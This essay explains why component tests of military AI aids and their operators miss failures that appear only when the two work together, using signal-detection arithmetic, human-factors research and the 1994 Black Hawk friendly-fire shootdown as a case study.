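# Failures of human-machine teams that component tests miss, and how to test for them in military AI

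## Background: joint systems, component tests and the failures in question

Armed forces pair operators with software that searches, steers, warns or recommends, and some failures arise only when the two work together. Suppose an army buys a target-recognition aid that draws boxes around possible vehicles in drone video and leaves the decision to a human operator. In its accuracy test, the aid marks 90 of 100 vehicles, as the contract requires. The operators pass their own qualification by finding 92 of the same 100 without the aid, including 84 of the 90 it marked and eight of the ten it missed. When they work with the aid, they confirm 87 of the 90 marked vehicles but find only one of the ten unmarked ones, because they have stopped searching the parts of the picture that have no box. Together they report 88 vehicles, four fewer than the operators found alone, although the aid and the operators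 each passed their test.

The case is invented, but *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report that advises the US Air Force, warns that people with AI support can perform objectively worse than people without it. A *team-level failure* is a harmful outcome of this sort, caused by how operators and automation interact, and it can occur even when each part meets its own specification.

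### What a component test measures

A component test examines one part alone, such as an algorithm on stored images or an operator without the machine. For an algorithm that labels things, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) starts from four counts: correct marks, false marks, misses and empty scenes correctly left unmarked. The usual scores are ratios of these counts. The detection rate (also "recall") is the share of real targets that the algorithm marks. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty scenes that it marks. Precision is the share of its marks that are right, and accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right. Accuracy can mislead badly when targets are rare. The department gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be right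 almost every time but useless because it would never warn of an attack.

Precision has a different weakness, which matters more to the operator. It depends on how common vehicles are in the images. If 1,000 empty images are added to the aid's test and it marks 50 of them, its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, and 90 of its 140 marks are right, a precision of 64 percent. On a quiet road, with only ten vehicles to the same 1,000 empty images, the same detection and false-alarm rates produce nine correct marks and 50 false ones, and precision drops to about 15 percent. Although the algorithm hasn't changed, most of the boxes the operator sees are now wrong, and the operator may well start to dismiss them.

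Other component tests cover reliability (how long hardware and software run before they fail) and operator qualification (whether a person can carry out the procedures to a set standard). All of them get a repeatable score by holding conditions constant. The algorithm's test fixes the images, the mix of targets and empty scenes, and the confidence threshold at which the software draws a box, and it runs without an operator. The operator's test either leaves the machine out or uses one that behaves as the manual describes. Neither test lets the operator's habits change in response to the machine.

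A line of arithmetic shows what drops out:

joint detection rate = d × c + (1 − d) × u

Here d is the aid's detection rate, c is the chance that the operator confirms a vehicle the aid has marked, and u is the chance that the operator finds one the aid has missed. In the opening case d is 0.90, c is about 0.97 and u is 0.10, which gives 0.88. While d can be measured from the stored images, c and u can't be measured from the qualification test, because both describe an operator who has the aid switched on.

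Component tests also hold the workplace constant. The National Academies describe a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The causes lay in the clinics' social and physical surroundings, and the researchers discovered them only by going there. This problem is wider than an operator misreading a machine, but the good laboratory score hid it in the same way.

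### Developmental and operational tests

Defence ministries organise their testing mainly by the question a test is meant to answer, rather than by how much of the system it includes. *Developmental testing* checks whether the system meets its specification. AcqNotes' *Developmental Test & Evaluation*, a page on an unofficial reference site for US defence procurement, describes it as a check, normally carried out by the contractor, on technical specifications and contract requirements. *Operational testing* checks whether ordinary users can do the mission with the system. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine effectiveness and suitability for combat use by "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results.

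Engineers similarly distinguish verification from validation. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), verification assesses how well a system meets a specification requirement, and validation assesses whether it meets the operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. A developmental tester would check that the target-recognition aid marks 90 percent of vehicles at the stated range and light. An operational tester would give the aid to an ordinary unit, with that unit's usual training, fatigue and radio traffic, and count the vehicles the unit finds.

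Developmental testing covers single parts and the integration of hardware with software, and it can include people, so it is not the same as component testing. DAU's *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, calls for developmental tests in which actual operators perform end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment. Operational tests can also cover less than a whole system, since the statutory definition extends to a "key component" of a weapon. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) treats level and realism as separate choices, so testers can experiment on a component, a subsystem or the full system, with more or less operational realism at each. Whether a test is called developmental or operational is therefore a poor guide to whether it could have exposed a team-level failure.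 An early test with real operators and a difficult scenario might expose a failure that a late test would miss if it used a hand-picked crew and a machine that behaves as expected.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the Pentagon's rules specifically for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, but the usual order of developmental tests, then operational tests, assumes that the system stays roughly the same afterwards. The National Academies judged this reasonable for deterministic systems but unsustainable for systems with embedded AI, whose code changes continually. They want tests with users before each update is released, particularly if it changes the display or the system's behaviour. An update that improves an aid's detection rate could still make the aid behave differently from what its operators have learned to expect.

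### The joint system and its failures

A *joint cognitive system* consists of people and machines working as a unit, and it is judged by what the unit achieves. The engineering psychologist David Woods gave an early account in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He defines a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change its actions. A joint one combines human and artificial cognitive systems. His example is a computer consultant, a program that asks its user for data and returns a solution. If the system is only the program, it succeeds when its solutions are usually correct, but if the system includes the user, it succeeds when the two do better together than either could alone. Including the user also means assessing two jobs that the program's designers had left to the user, collecting the data and catching the bad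 solutions.

"Team" is a narrower term than "joint cognitive system". In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for the Pentagon's operational test office, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) hold that a team's performance cannot be predicted from what is known about its members. They count a machine as a teammate only if it pursues the same goal as the humans, affects the situation and coordinates its actions with theirs. They class a machine that needs direct instruction and only completes its assigned functions as a tool. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* likewise excludes a soldier's gun, helmet and map from the team. By these criteria the target-recognition aid is also a tool, but its operators still form a joint cognitive system with it, and the failures below can occur with both tools and teammates.

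Six terms cover most of them.

*Automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. For example, a drone turns for home mid-search because its fuel-reserve rule has taken effect, and the crew, unaware of the rule, start looking for a fault. The software may have worked as specified, so a tester cannot identify a surprise from its log alone and must also know what the crew expected.

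A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator acts as if the automation were in one mode when it is in another. For example, an air-defence operator might look away from the console, believing the system will wait for a command to fire, when it is set to fire unless someone stops it. Mode confusion often leads to an automation surprise, but it can go unnoticed if nothing happens that the two modes would handle differently.

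*Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity* occurs when an operator who has been monitoring a system rather than controlling it loses awareness of the situation, and so takes over slowly or badly. For example, someone who has watched a vehicle drive itself for two hours gets the controls back at a washed-out bridge and needs twenty seconds to work out the speed, the heading and where the rest of the convoy is. Researchers often measure this delay as recovery time.

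A *miscoordinated handoff* is a transfer of control authority that leaves the parties with different beliefs about who commands a function, or leaves the receiver without the information needed to command it. For example, one ground station releases a drone to another, but the second crew takes the message as notice of a later transfer, so nobody flies the drone for half a minute. Sometimes two stations both send commands, and each crew believes that only its own take effect.

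A *commission error* occurs when an operator follows a wrong automated cue. For example, the aid marks a tractor as an armoured vehicle, and an operator who would have recognised the tractor in an unmarked image reports an armoured vehicle.

An *omission error* occurs when a person misses something because the automation did not flag it. The operators in the opening case made seven such errors when they used the aid and overlooked seven vehicles they would have found without it.

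The categories overlap, and a single accident may involve several of them. Commission and omission errors, however, are simply related to the component scores. If the aid draws 50 false boxes and operators accept one in ten, they make five commission errors. Testing the algorithm alone shows how many opportunities for error there are, but only a test with operators shows how often those opportunities lead to errors.

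Official guidance covers many of these failures but groups them differently. In a guidebook, the Department of Defense lists consequences of neglecting human-autonomy teaming in tests, including human expectations that do not match what the system can do, misaligned responsibility and authority, and people overwhelmed by monitoring. The department acknowledges that its models and measures for such teams are neither comprehensive nor mature. The guidebook also does not cover the whole problem, because it excludes decision aids that do not physically act, such as software that only draws boxes on video.

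These failures can occur even when no algorithm is at fault. The Department of Defense defines emergent behaviour as coherent behaviour of a system that one could not readily predict from its components. Its example is a call with a time lag, where people tend to speak at the same moment and then fall silent together. Each speaker is behaving normally, and the line may meet its specification.

### What each kind of evidence can show

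Accident investigations and other case reports help explain how failures happen. Investigators can often use recordings and interviews to establish which mode was active, what the crew believed and when they learned otherwise. But they seldom know how many similar operations went well, because nobody writes reports on those. A reader therefore cannot tell from one botched handoff whether such failures happen once in fifty handoffs or once in fifty thousand. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a missed warning look more obvious than it was at the time.

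In laboratory experiments, researchers can measure how an aid changes error rates by assigning some operators to work with it and others without it. But those rates also depend on the experimental conditions. Targets have to appear often enough to yield data within an hour or two, the participants may be students, and their errors harm nobody. If volunteers in a laboratory overlook 30 percent of unmarked targets, that rate is not a sound forecast for a night watch on which a target appears once a week. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to real operations than its size.

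Analysts can do a hazard analysis without an accident to study or participants to observe. In STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, they take each command that a person or machine can give and work out how it could lead to harm if the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it too long. This identifies ways harm could occur without showing how often they would. The results help testers decide what to try, but they cannot show that a crew would make a particular mistake.

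In human-in-the-loop trials, operators work with the real or simulated system, and testers can introduce an *off-nominal event*, a rare or unexpected condition such as a lost data link or a false radar track. These trials can show how crews handle the events that testers thought to include, but they don't show how often those events will occur in service. Crews who suspect a trick are also likely to be more alert than usual. On simulation, the National Academies hold that testbeds without elements of real-world uncertainty will necessarily miss something critical.

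Wojton and colleagues warn that mission outcomes alone will not reveal a team's vulnerabilities. In a trial, a crew may find every vehicle while misunderstanding the aid's mode throughout, if the misunderstanding happened to cause no errors that day. Measures of joint performance therefore have to cover the interaction between crew and aid as well as the result.

Operational tests come closest to real use, but they usually include few missions. If a unit completes n missions without a given failure, and the missions are independent and alike, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Sixty missions without the failure are therefore compatible with a rate of one in twenty, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000. Real missions vary, which makes the problem worse. The Department of Defense estimates that the combinations of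 weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates an autonomous system may encounter could easily number in the billions or trillions, so any test covers very few of them.

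## The theoretical case that component results do not predict team results

The argument that separate scores for an aid and its operators can't predict the team's result is older than machine learning. If they could, armed forces could skip most joint trials. The argument grew out of process plants and cockpits, where automation had taken over routine control and left people with a different job from the one they had learned.

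### How automating a task changes the operator's job

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She started from designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator usually has to monitor whether the automation is working correctly and take over, or call someone who can, when it isn't.

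Taking over requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. This skill fades without practice, so a once-skilled operator may handle the controls like a beginner after a long spell of monitoring. If the process starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is at fault or the last correction was too large. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and by then their skill has faded.

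Taking over also requires knowledge. Operators recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that people would understand or remember much of what they learned in a classroom without practical exercises. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which she calls working storage, made up of the predictions and decisions they have already made about it. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who gets control back from a machine without warning has no time to do so and must act on very little information, which is how out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity arises.

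Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an operator who never tired could not check a computer's decisions in real time if it decided faster and took more factors into account than a person can. The operator could only judge whether the decisions looked acceptable, yet the designers may have installed the computer because they thought human judgement inadequate for those decisions.

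Bainbridge reasoned mostly from other people's studies, and she put some of her conclusions in absolute terms. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on armoured-vehicle crews, is more cautious, describing people as poorly suited to monitoring for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep. Bainbridge's evidence on automation is also mixed. She reports a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a computer aid made the system's results worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. But Ephrath and L. R. Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand and a complex cockpit simulator better with an autopilot. Automation may therefore help or hurt, perhaps depending on how busy the operator is. In both cases, the operator's score without the machine measures performance in a job the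 operator no longer does.

Bainbridge also mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those people's skills. A trial of a target-recognition aid could have the same problem. If all the operators learned to search video before the aid arrived, they may catch vehicles that recruits trained only with the aid would overlook, and the trial results will be too favourable a forecast of how those recruits would perform.

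### Why the joint system is the thing to test

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out their account of cognitive systems in 1983. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) explains the reasoning that led to joint cognitive systems. Engineers had long used lists of what people and machines each do better to decide which should perform each function. Using such lists means assuming that a designer can replace a person with a machine at one step without changing the other steps. Hollnagel and Dekker call this the substitution principle and argue that it generally fails when the parts interact.

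They describe the interaction using a standard model from computing, the finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed set of inputs, outputs and internal states, and with two rules:

next state = λ(current state, input)

next output = δ(current state, input)

In a joint system, a person supplies each input after reading the machine's last output, which depended on what the person did before. If the machine has no rule for the input, it may do nothing or go to a default state. If the input triggers a rule that the person did not have in mind, the machine may enter a state that nobody anticipated. For example, an air-defence operator who is mistaken about the console's mode may press a button that would have been right in the other mode, and the software will respond exactly as specified. A software test can confirm that λ and δ are correct, but its inputs come from a script that fixes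 in advance what the operator will read and press.

Hollnagel and Dekker call the job that designers have in mind "work-as-imagined" and the job that people actually do "work-as-done". They illustrate the difference with a study by Richard Cook and Woods of anaesthetic teams who had received new monitoring equipment for heart operations. Before each procedure, technicians had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors and call up a particular window so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although it took all this work to produce.

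Such workarounds can make a joint system perform better than its design alone would allow. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that many joint systems perform adequately only because people are resourceful in coping with uncommunicative machines. Component scores may therefore underestimate a team's performance as well as overestimate it. A good result in a joint trial also needs careful interpretation, because it may depend on a workaround that a tired or newly formed crew would not manage.

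### What partners need from each other

Research on how people coordinate suggests which features of the interaction matter. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) builds on the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation. It defines joint activity as work in which the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on each other. The parties must be able to predict one another reasonably well and redirect one another when conditions change. They also need *common ground*, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let them interpret each other's signals.

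One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice. If a third person arranged this and the drivers never confirmed it with each other, Alice may see Bob take a wrong turn, conclude that he now knows the way, and drive on without him. Both could easily pass a driving test, but their results would not predict whether the convoy would stay together.

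Teammates who share routines also learn from what a colleague does not do. If a colleague always calls out a certain hazard, silence suggests to them that the hazard is absent. The operator of a target-recognition aid may likewise assume that a part of the picture without a box contains no target. This inference is reasonable when the aid rarely misses, but it is wrong when the aid does miss a target, which is when a second search would have helped.

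Messages raise a similar problem. Klein, Feltovich and their colleagues write that after someone sends a message, the recipient must notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. A test that confirms a data link delivers messages covers none of these steps.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) applies the same requirements to machines. It describes an aircraft whose wings ice up unevenly. The automation compensates for the unequal lift without any signal to the crew, who may not notice the trouble until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch as control changes hands. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to sound too early or too late. Making the machine more adaptable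 can also make it harder for operators to predict.

The 2004 paper concluded that no automation, existing or on the horizon, could fully take on the obligations that human partners accept towards each other. In their 2022 report, the National Academies still found that AI systems fell substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate. The report also discusses an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks the word "teammate" may mislead users and prefers terms such as "supertools", which make it clear that people remain in control. The National Academies keep the word because it directs attention to coordination and interdependence. The choice of word makes little difference to testing, because predictability and common ground are relations between a particular machine and particular people, and testers can measure them only with both present.

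### The arithmetic of shared misses

For detection tasks, much of the argument comes down to one conditional probability. If operators confirm every real target the aid marks, the earlier formula for the joint detection rate gives the team's miss rate as a simple product:

P(team misses) = P(aid misses) × P(human misses, given that the aid missed)

The component tests supply the first factor and the human's overall miss rate, which may be very different from the second factor.

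Suppose an aid misses 10 of 100 targets and a human operator working unaided misses 20 percent. If their misses are independent, the operator also misses 20 percent of the ten targets the aid misses, so the team misses two. But if operators search less carefully where the aid has drawn no box, and miss 60 percent of the targets there, the team misses six. Both component scores stay the same because the aid still misses 10 of the stored images and the same operators would still miss 20 percent if they repeated the unaided test. An army that needed to find 97 targets in 100 would approve the system on the first calculation, but its units would then find 94. A trial that tested only whether the aid helps would not reveal the shortfall, because the team would still do better than either the aid or the operator alone.

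Independence can fail in two ways. First, the aid and the human may find the same targets difficult, such as vehicles under camouflage nets. The human's usual 20 misses could then include six of the aid's ten, even if the human's behaviour did not change. The component scores alone allow anywhere from zero to ten shared misses, but testers can easily find the actual number by giving the aid and the human the same images and comparing their misses target by target.

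The other possibility is that operators behave differently when the aid is on, which comparing separate tests cannot detect. In the invented drone-video case, operators working alone missed only two of the ten vehicles that the aid missed, so a target-by-target comparison would have predicted two shared misses. With the aid on, operators missed nine of those ten. Operators may also reject some correct marks, which adds a second term to the team's misses: P(aid marks) × P(human rejects, given a correct mark). This term also depends on how operators respond to the aid.

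The conditional rate may not stay constant, either. Bainbridge cites H. W. Sinaiko's observation that people left most of the responsibility to the computer when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She also warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting the computer. A trial that has many failures in one afternoon could also reduce operators' trust, and would then measure how often they miss failures when they are more suspicious than operators in service.

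### The best alarm threshold for the detector and for the team

Joint performance also depends on how readily the machine raises an alarm. In signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, an observer receives evidence of varying strength and answers "signal" when it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that the theory separates the accuracy of an observer's decisions from any bias towards one answer. The theory also applies to a human, a machine or the two together, so testers can score all three on the same scale.

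Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used the theory to model an operator who works with an automatic alarm. The operator and the alarm each monitor a noisy channel of information, and the two channels are partly correlated. When the alarm sounds, the operator may examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best detection and false-alarm rates. In the model, this threshold does not give the best joint performance, which depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy. Sorkin and Woods conclude that designers could make large gains by setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

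A much simpler example than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how workload can have this effect. In one hour, a detector examines 1,000 scenes, 20 of which contain a vehicle. The operator checks only the scenes the detector marks, in no particular order, and judges each one correctly.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles marked, out of 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Empty scenes marked, out of 980 | 98 | 10 |
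| Marks to check | 117 | 26 |
| Vehicles found by an operator with time for 40 checks | 6 or 7 on average | 16 |
| Vehicles found by an operator with time for 120 checks | 19 | 16 |

If a missed vehicle counts as much as 40 false alarms, the low threshold is better for the detector alone, with a weighted error total of 138 against 170 at the high threshold. It is also better for an operator who has time to check every mark. But a busy operator using the low threshold checks only about a third of the marks and finds fewer than half as many vehicles as at the high threshold. A contractor could therefore tune the detector to its best score, meet the contract and leave a busy unit worse at finding vehicles.

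Sorkin and Woods used a model to show that the best threshold for the machine alone can differ from the best threshold for the team, but they didn't measure the difference for any real crew. To measure it, testers would have to try several thresholds with representative operators at realistic workloads. A trial using only the contractor's chosen threshold might reveal poor team performance, but it wouldn't show whether another threshold would fix it.

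### Whether "emergent" is too strong a word

Sorkin and Woods derived joint performance on paper from descriptions of the alarm and the operator, which also suggests an objection. If this is possible, team-level failures follow from facts about the parts, and calling them emergent only means that nobody has modelled the operator well enough.

The objection is partly right, because anyone who knows the 60 percent figure can calculate the six missed targets. But that figure describes an operator working with the aid switched on, so a modeller has to get it from joint trials or from a theory reliable enough to replace them.

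*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested how well people detected signals with and without an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. It compared the results with several models of how people might combine the aid's advice with their own evidence, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. These models can predict different team scores from the same component scores, so a tester needs data from aided operators to choose between them. The National Academies found only descriptive models, not computational ones, for human-AI teams in general.

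Hollnagel and Dekker take a stronger position. They argue that designers cannot account for every interpretation of information, because people interpret it differently in different contexts. They may be right, but a tester can estimate a miss rate without foreseeing every interpretation, just as an insurer can set a premium without foreseeing each accident. The case for joint testing requires only the more modest claim that ordinary component scores leave out how people behave when they work with the machine, and that no available model can be trusted to predict that behavior.

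### The dispute over folk models

Researchers also disagree about what a model of the operator should contain. A common explanation for the extra misses is that the operators became complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion treated as a scientific one. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people easily apply them to situations they were not meant to describe. They want researchers to focus more on characteristics of performance and less on inferred states of mind.

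Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending situation awareness (roughly, an operator's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. These three concepts do not include complacency, the main example in the original attack. They point to a large body of experiments and argue that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and operators' own reports. They also say the concepts are falsifiable and distinct from performance, which matters because a measure that only restated the miss rate could not explain that rate.

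Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argued that a model linking complacency to biased attention and lost situation awareness is circular. Such an explanation is circular if investigators blame an operator's lost awareness on complacency, but their only evidence of complacency is the lost awareness. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) replies that Dekker had tacitly adopted one of several approaches to situation awareness, and that systems, rather than people, lose it.

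Testers can measure the conditional miss rate without taking a side, by counting the targets that the aid left unmarked and how many of those the operators report. This fits Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to study performance. But the result applies to the conditions of the trial, and a commander may want a forecast for a longer watch or a busier sector. A concept such as workload could help with that forecast if testers measure it separately and it predicts misses that they have not yet counted. Testers could hold complacency to the same standard. If it means that operators stop searching the unmarked parts of the picture, testers can check with an eye-tracker. If the operators' eyes still cover those parts as thoroughly as before but the misses continue, complacency in that sense is not the cause.

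## Accident investigation: the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both the fighters and the helicopters. The machines involved identified aircraft, labelled them on screens and carried messages, all without AI. People drew wrong conclusions from what the screens displayed and from what was missing.

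An Air Force accident board spent six weeks on the case and took testimony from 137 witnesses. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, later reviewed the board's work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson drew on both investigations and two books about the accident to reconstruct the sequence of events.

### The sequence of events

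Since 1991 a coalition had enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel to protect Kurdish refugees. The Air Force supplied fighters and an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), a radar aircraft that works as a flying control tower. The Army's Black Hawk helicopters carried supplies and passengers. Aboard the AWACS, an en-route controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the no-fly zone, a zone controller handled those inside it, and a senior director supervised both. An officer called the *airborne command element*, also aboard, represented the air commanders and could order pilots to break off an attack.

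Standing orders required fighters to sweep the zone by radar before any other aircraft entered. The Black Hawks had an official exemption because they flew so often to Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. That morning the helicopters entered about an hour ahead of the fighters, checked in with the en-route controller and landed at Zakhu. Half an hour later they took off for Irbil, deep in the zone, and reported their destination by its code name, "Lima". The en-route controller didn't know which town "Lima" meant and didn't look it up.

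The helicopter crews also left their transponder code and radio frequency unchanged when they entered the zone. Each coalition aircraft carried a transponder, which answers coded radio queries so that others can recognise the aircraft as friendly. In Mode I, the general identification mode, the code that day was 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. Mode IV was encrypted and identified aircraft more reliably. The Black Hawk crews kept Mode I on 42 and their radios on the en-route frequency, while the F-15 pilots switched to 52 and the zone frequency.

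Before the fighters arrived, the helicopters flew into mountainous terrain, and their signals faded from the AWACS screens. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and direction, but without the "H" that marked it as a helicopter. A surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen to draw his attention to the spot. The director didn't respond, and the software removed the arrow after 60 seconds. When the lead F-15 pilot checked in with the airborne command element, he learned of no changes to his briefing. A minute after the fighters entered the zone, the en-route controller deleted the helicopters' track.

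The lead pilot soon picked up a low, slow contact about 40 nautical miles away. He queried it in Mode I, got no friendly reply and reported the contact. The zone controller answered "clean there", meaning he had no radar return there. The pilot tried Mode IV, which showed a friendly reply for about a second and then none for four or five seconds. At about 20 nautical miles he reported the contact again, and a controller answered "hits there", meaning he now had radar returns. The answer for a known friendly aircraft would have been "paint there". By then the AWACS was receiving transponder replies from the helicopters, but the en-route controller, who had handled the helicopters all morning, marked the returns as "unknown".

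The rules of engagement, which set out what pilots must do before firing, next required a visual check. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to their side, and saw them for three or four seconds. He compared them with silhouettes in a guide and identified them as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made a pass of two or three seconds and called "tally two". He later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation. The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was "engaged", made a last Mode I query, got no friendly reply, and fired. His wingman shot down the other helicopter about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

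### STAMP, level by level

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, uses the shootdown to try out STAMP, Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a control problem. In STAMP, a *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe, such as "no one fires on a friendly aircraft". A controller, which may be a person or a machine, enforces the constraint through commands. It chooses them using a *process model*, its picture of what is going on, and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. Each level of an organisation controls the one below through orders, training and equipment, and receives reports in return.

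An analyst using STAMP first maps these levels and the constraint each should enforce. The analyst then finds the commands that were wrong, late or missing, and asks what the controller believed at the time and why. STAMP does not attribute an accident to a single root cause. STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, uses the same ideas.

At the lowest level, the equipment, the constraint was that no weapon should be released at a friendly aircraft. Radio contact might have prevented the release, but the fighters' radios changed frequency many times a second to defeat jamming. One helicopter had an older, incompatible version of this technology. The other had the right version, but the air command had refused to supply the codes needed to synchronise it because not all the Army's helicopters had that version. The mistaken picture at this level was on the fighters' displays, which showed no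 lasting friendly reply from the aircraft.

The F-15 pilots had to identify every aircraft in the zone and follow the rules of engagement. But they made one inadequate pass each, did not report to the airborne command element, and fired without a clear confirmation. They believed there were no friendly aircraft in the zone, and most of their information supported this. Under their orders, they were to be the first aircraft into the zone. The daily schedule listed the helicopters' departure times only "as required", and the timeline the pilots carried on their knees omitted the helicopters. They were also poorly prepared to recognise a Black Hawk. In their most recent recognition training, 5 percent of the slides showed helicopters. The Army had taken its training photographs from the ground, and none showed the wing-mounted fuel tanks that made these Black Hawks resemble armed Hinds.

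The AWACS crew had to track every aircraft in the zone and warn fighter pilots about friendly ones, but none of them gave a warning. The zone controller had never taken control of the helicopters, because en-route controllers customarily kept them. The en-route controller thought they were still near the border, while the senior director assumed they had landed. Controllers and surveillance staff also disagreed about who was responsible for unidentified aircraft north of the 36th parallel. Two experienced instructors were aboard to help because it was the crew's first day working together, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

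The airborne command element, the officer who had to make sure that pilots followed the rules of engagement, gave no order. He heard the lead pilot's calls but expected the pilots to ask him before shooting. He presumed the Black Hawks had landed in the security zone near the border. He had a radar screen but testified that he did not know what its symbols meant. He also thought "engaged" meant the pilots were going down for a closer look.

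The task force above them had to give the Army and the Air Force consistent procedures and check that people followed them. It exempted the helicopters from the sweep rule without telling the fighter pilots, and it never set up a procedure for handing helicopters from one controller to another. A reorganisation in 1991 had removed the officer who linked the two services, and no one took over his duties. The task force's commander thought coordination was working, partly because he flew with an F-16 squadron whose pilots received the helicopters' schedules and assumed that every squadron received them. That squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedules because F-16s sometimes flew low. The F-15s did not fly low missions, and their squadron's leader had not asked for the schedules.

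### How sensible arrangements conflicted

According to Leveson and colleagues, the task force's commander testified that his staff had presented the helicopters' radio frequency to him as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jam radios. Presumably a crew on the zone frequency could not have counted on hearing anyone who was using those radios. The standing orders addressed the same problem by requiring F-15 pilots to use an ordinary radio mode when certain aircraft without the anti-jam equipment were in the zone, but the list of those aircraft did not include Black Hawks. Each side had a workable radio procedure, but the combination kept them from hearing each other.

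Staying on the en-route frequency also kept the helicopters under the en-route controller, while the fighter pilots talked to the zone controller. On short trips to Zakhu, this avoided two handoffs in a few minutes of flying. Leveson and colleagues suggest that the custom began for this reason and became unsafe when the helicopters flew deeper into the zone and stayed longer. However, Leveson writes in her later book that the Black Hawks had frequently flown that far during the previous three years. If so, a deep flight alone can't explain the accident, and the danger came from making one before the sweep, with faded tracks and a new AWACS crew.

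The AWACS sent its picture live to commanders on the ground, and the senior director argued at his court-martial that keeping a symbol for the helicopters with no signal behind it would have misled them. Deleting the track made the picture tidier but removed the crew's last visual reminder that helicopters were in the zone. The F-15 pilots then took silence from the AWACS and the transponders as evidence that no friendly aircraft were there. Like the teammates in Klein and colleagues' account of joint work, they relied on others to speak up.

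### Whether any component failed

Safety writers sometimes cite accidents like this one as failures in which no component failed. Leveson says the identification equipment is the only physical part that may not have worked as intended. That exception is important because a steady Mode IV reply would probably have stopped the attack.

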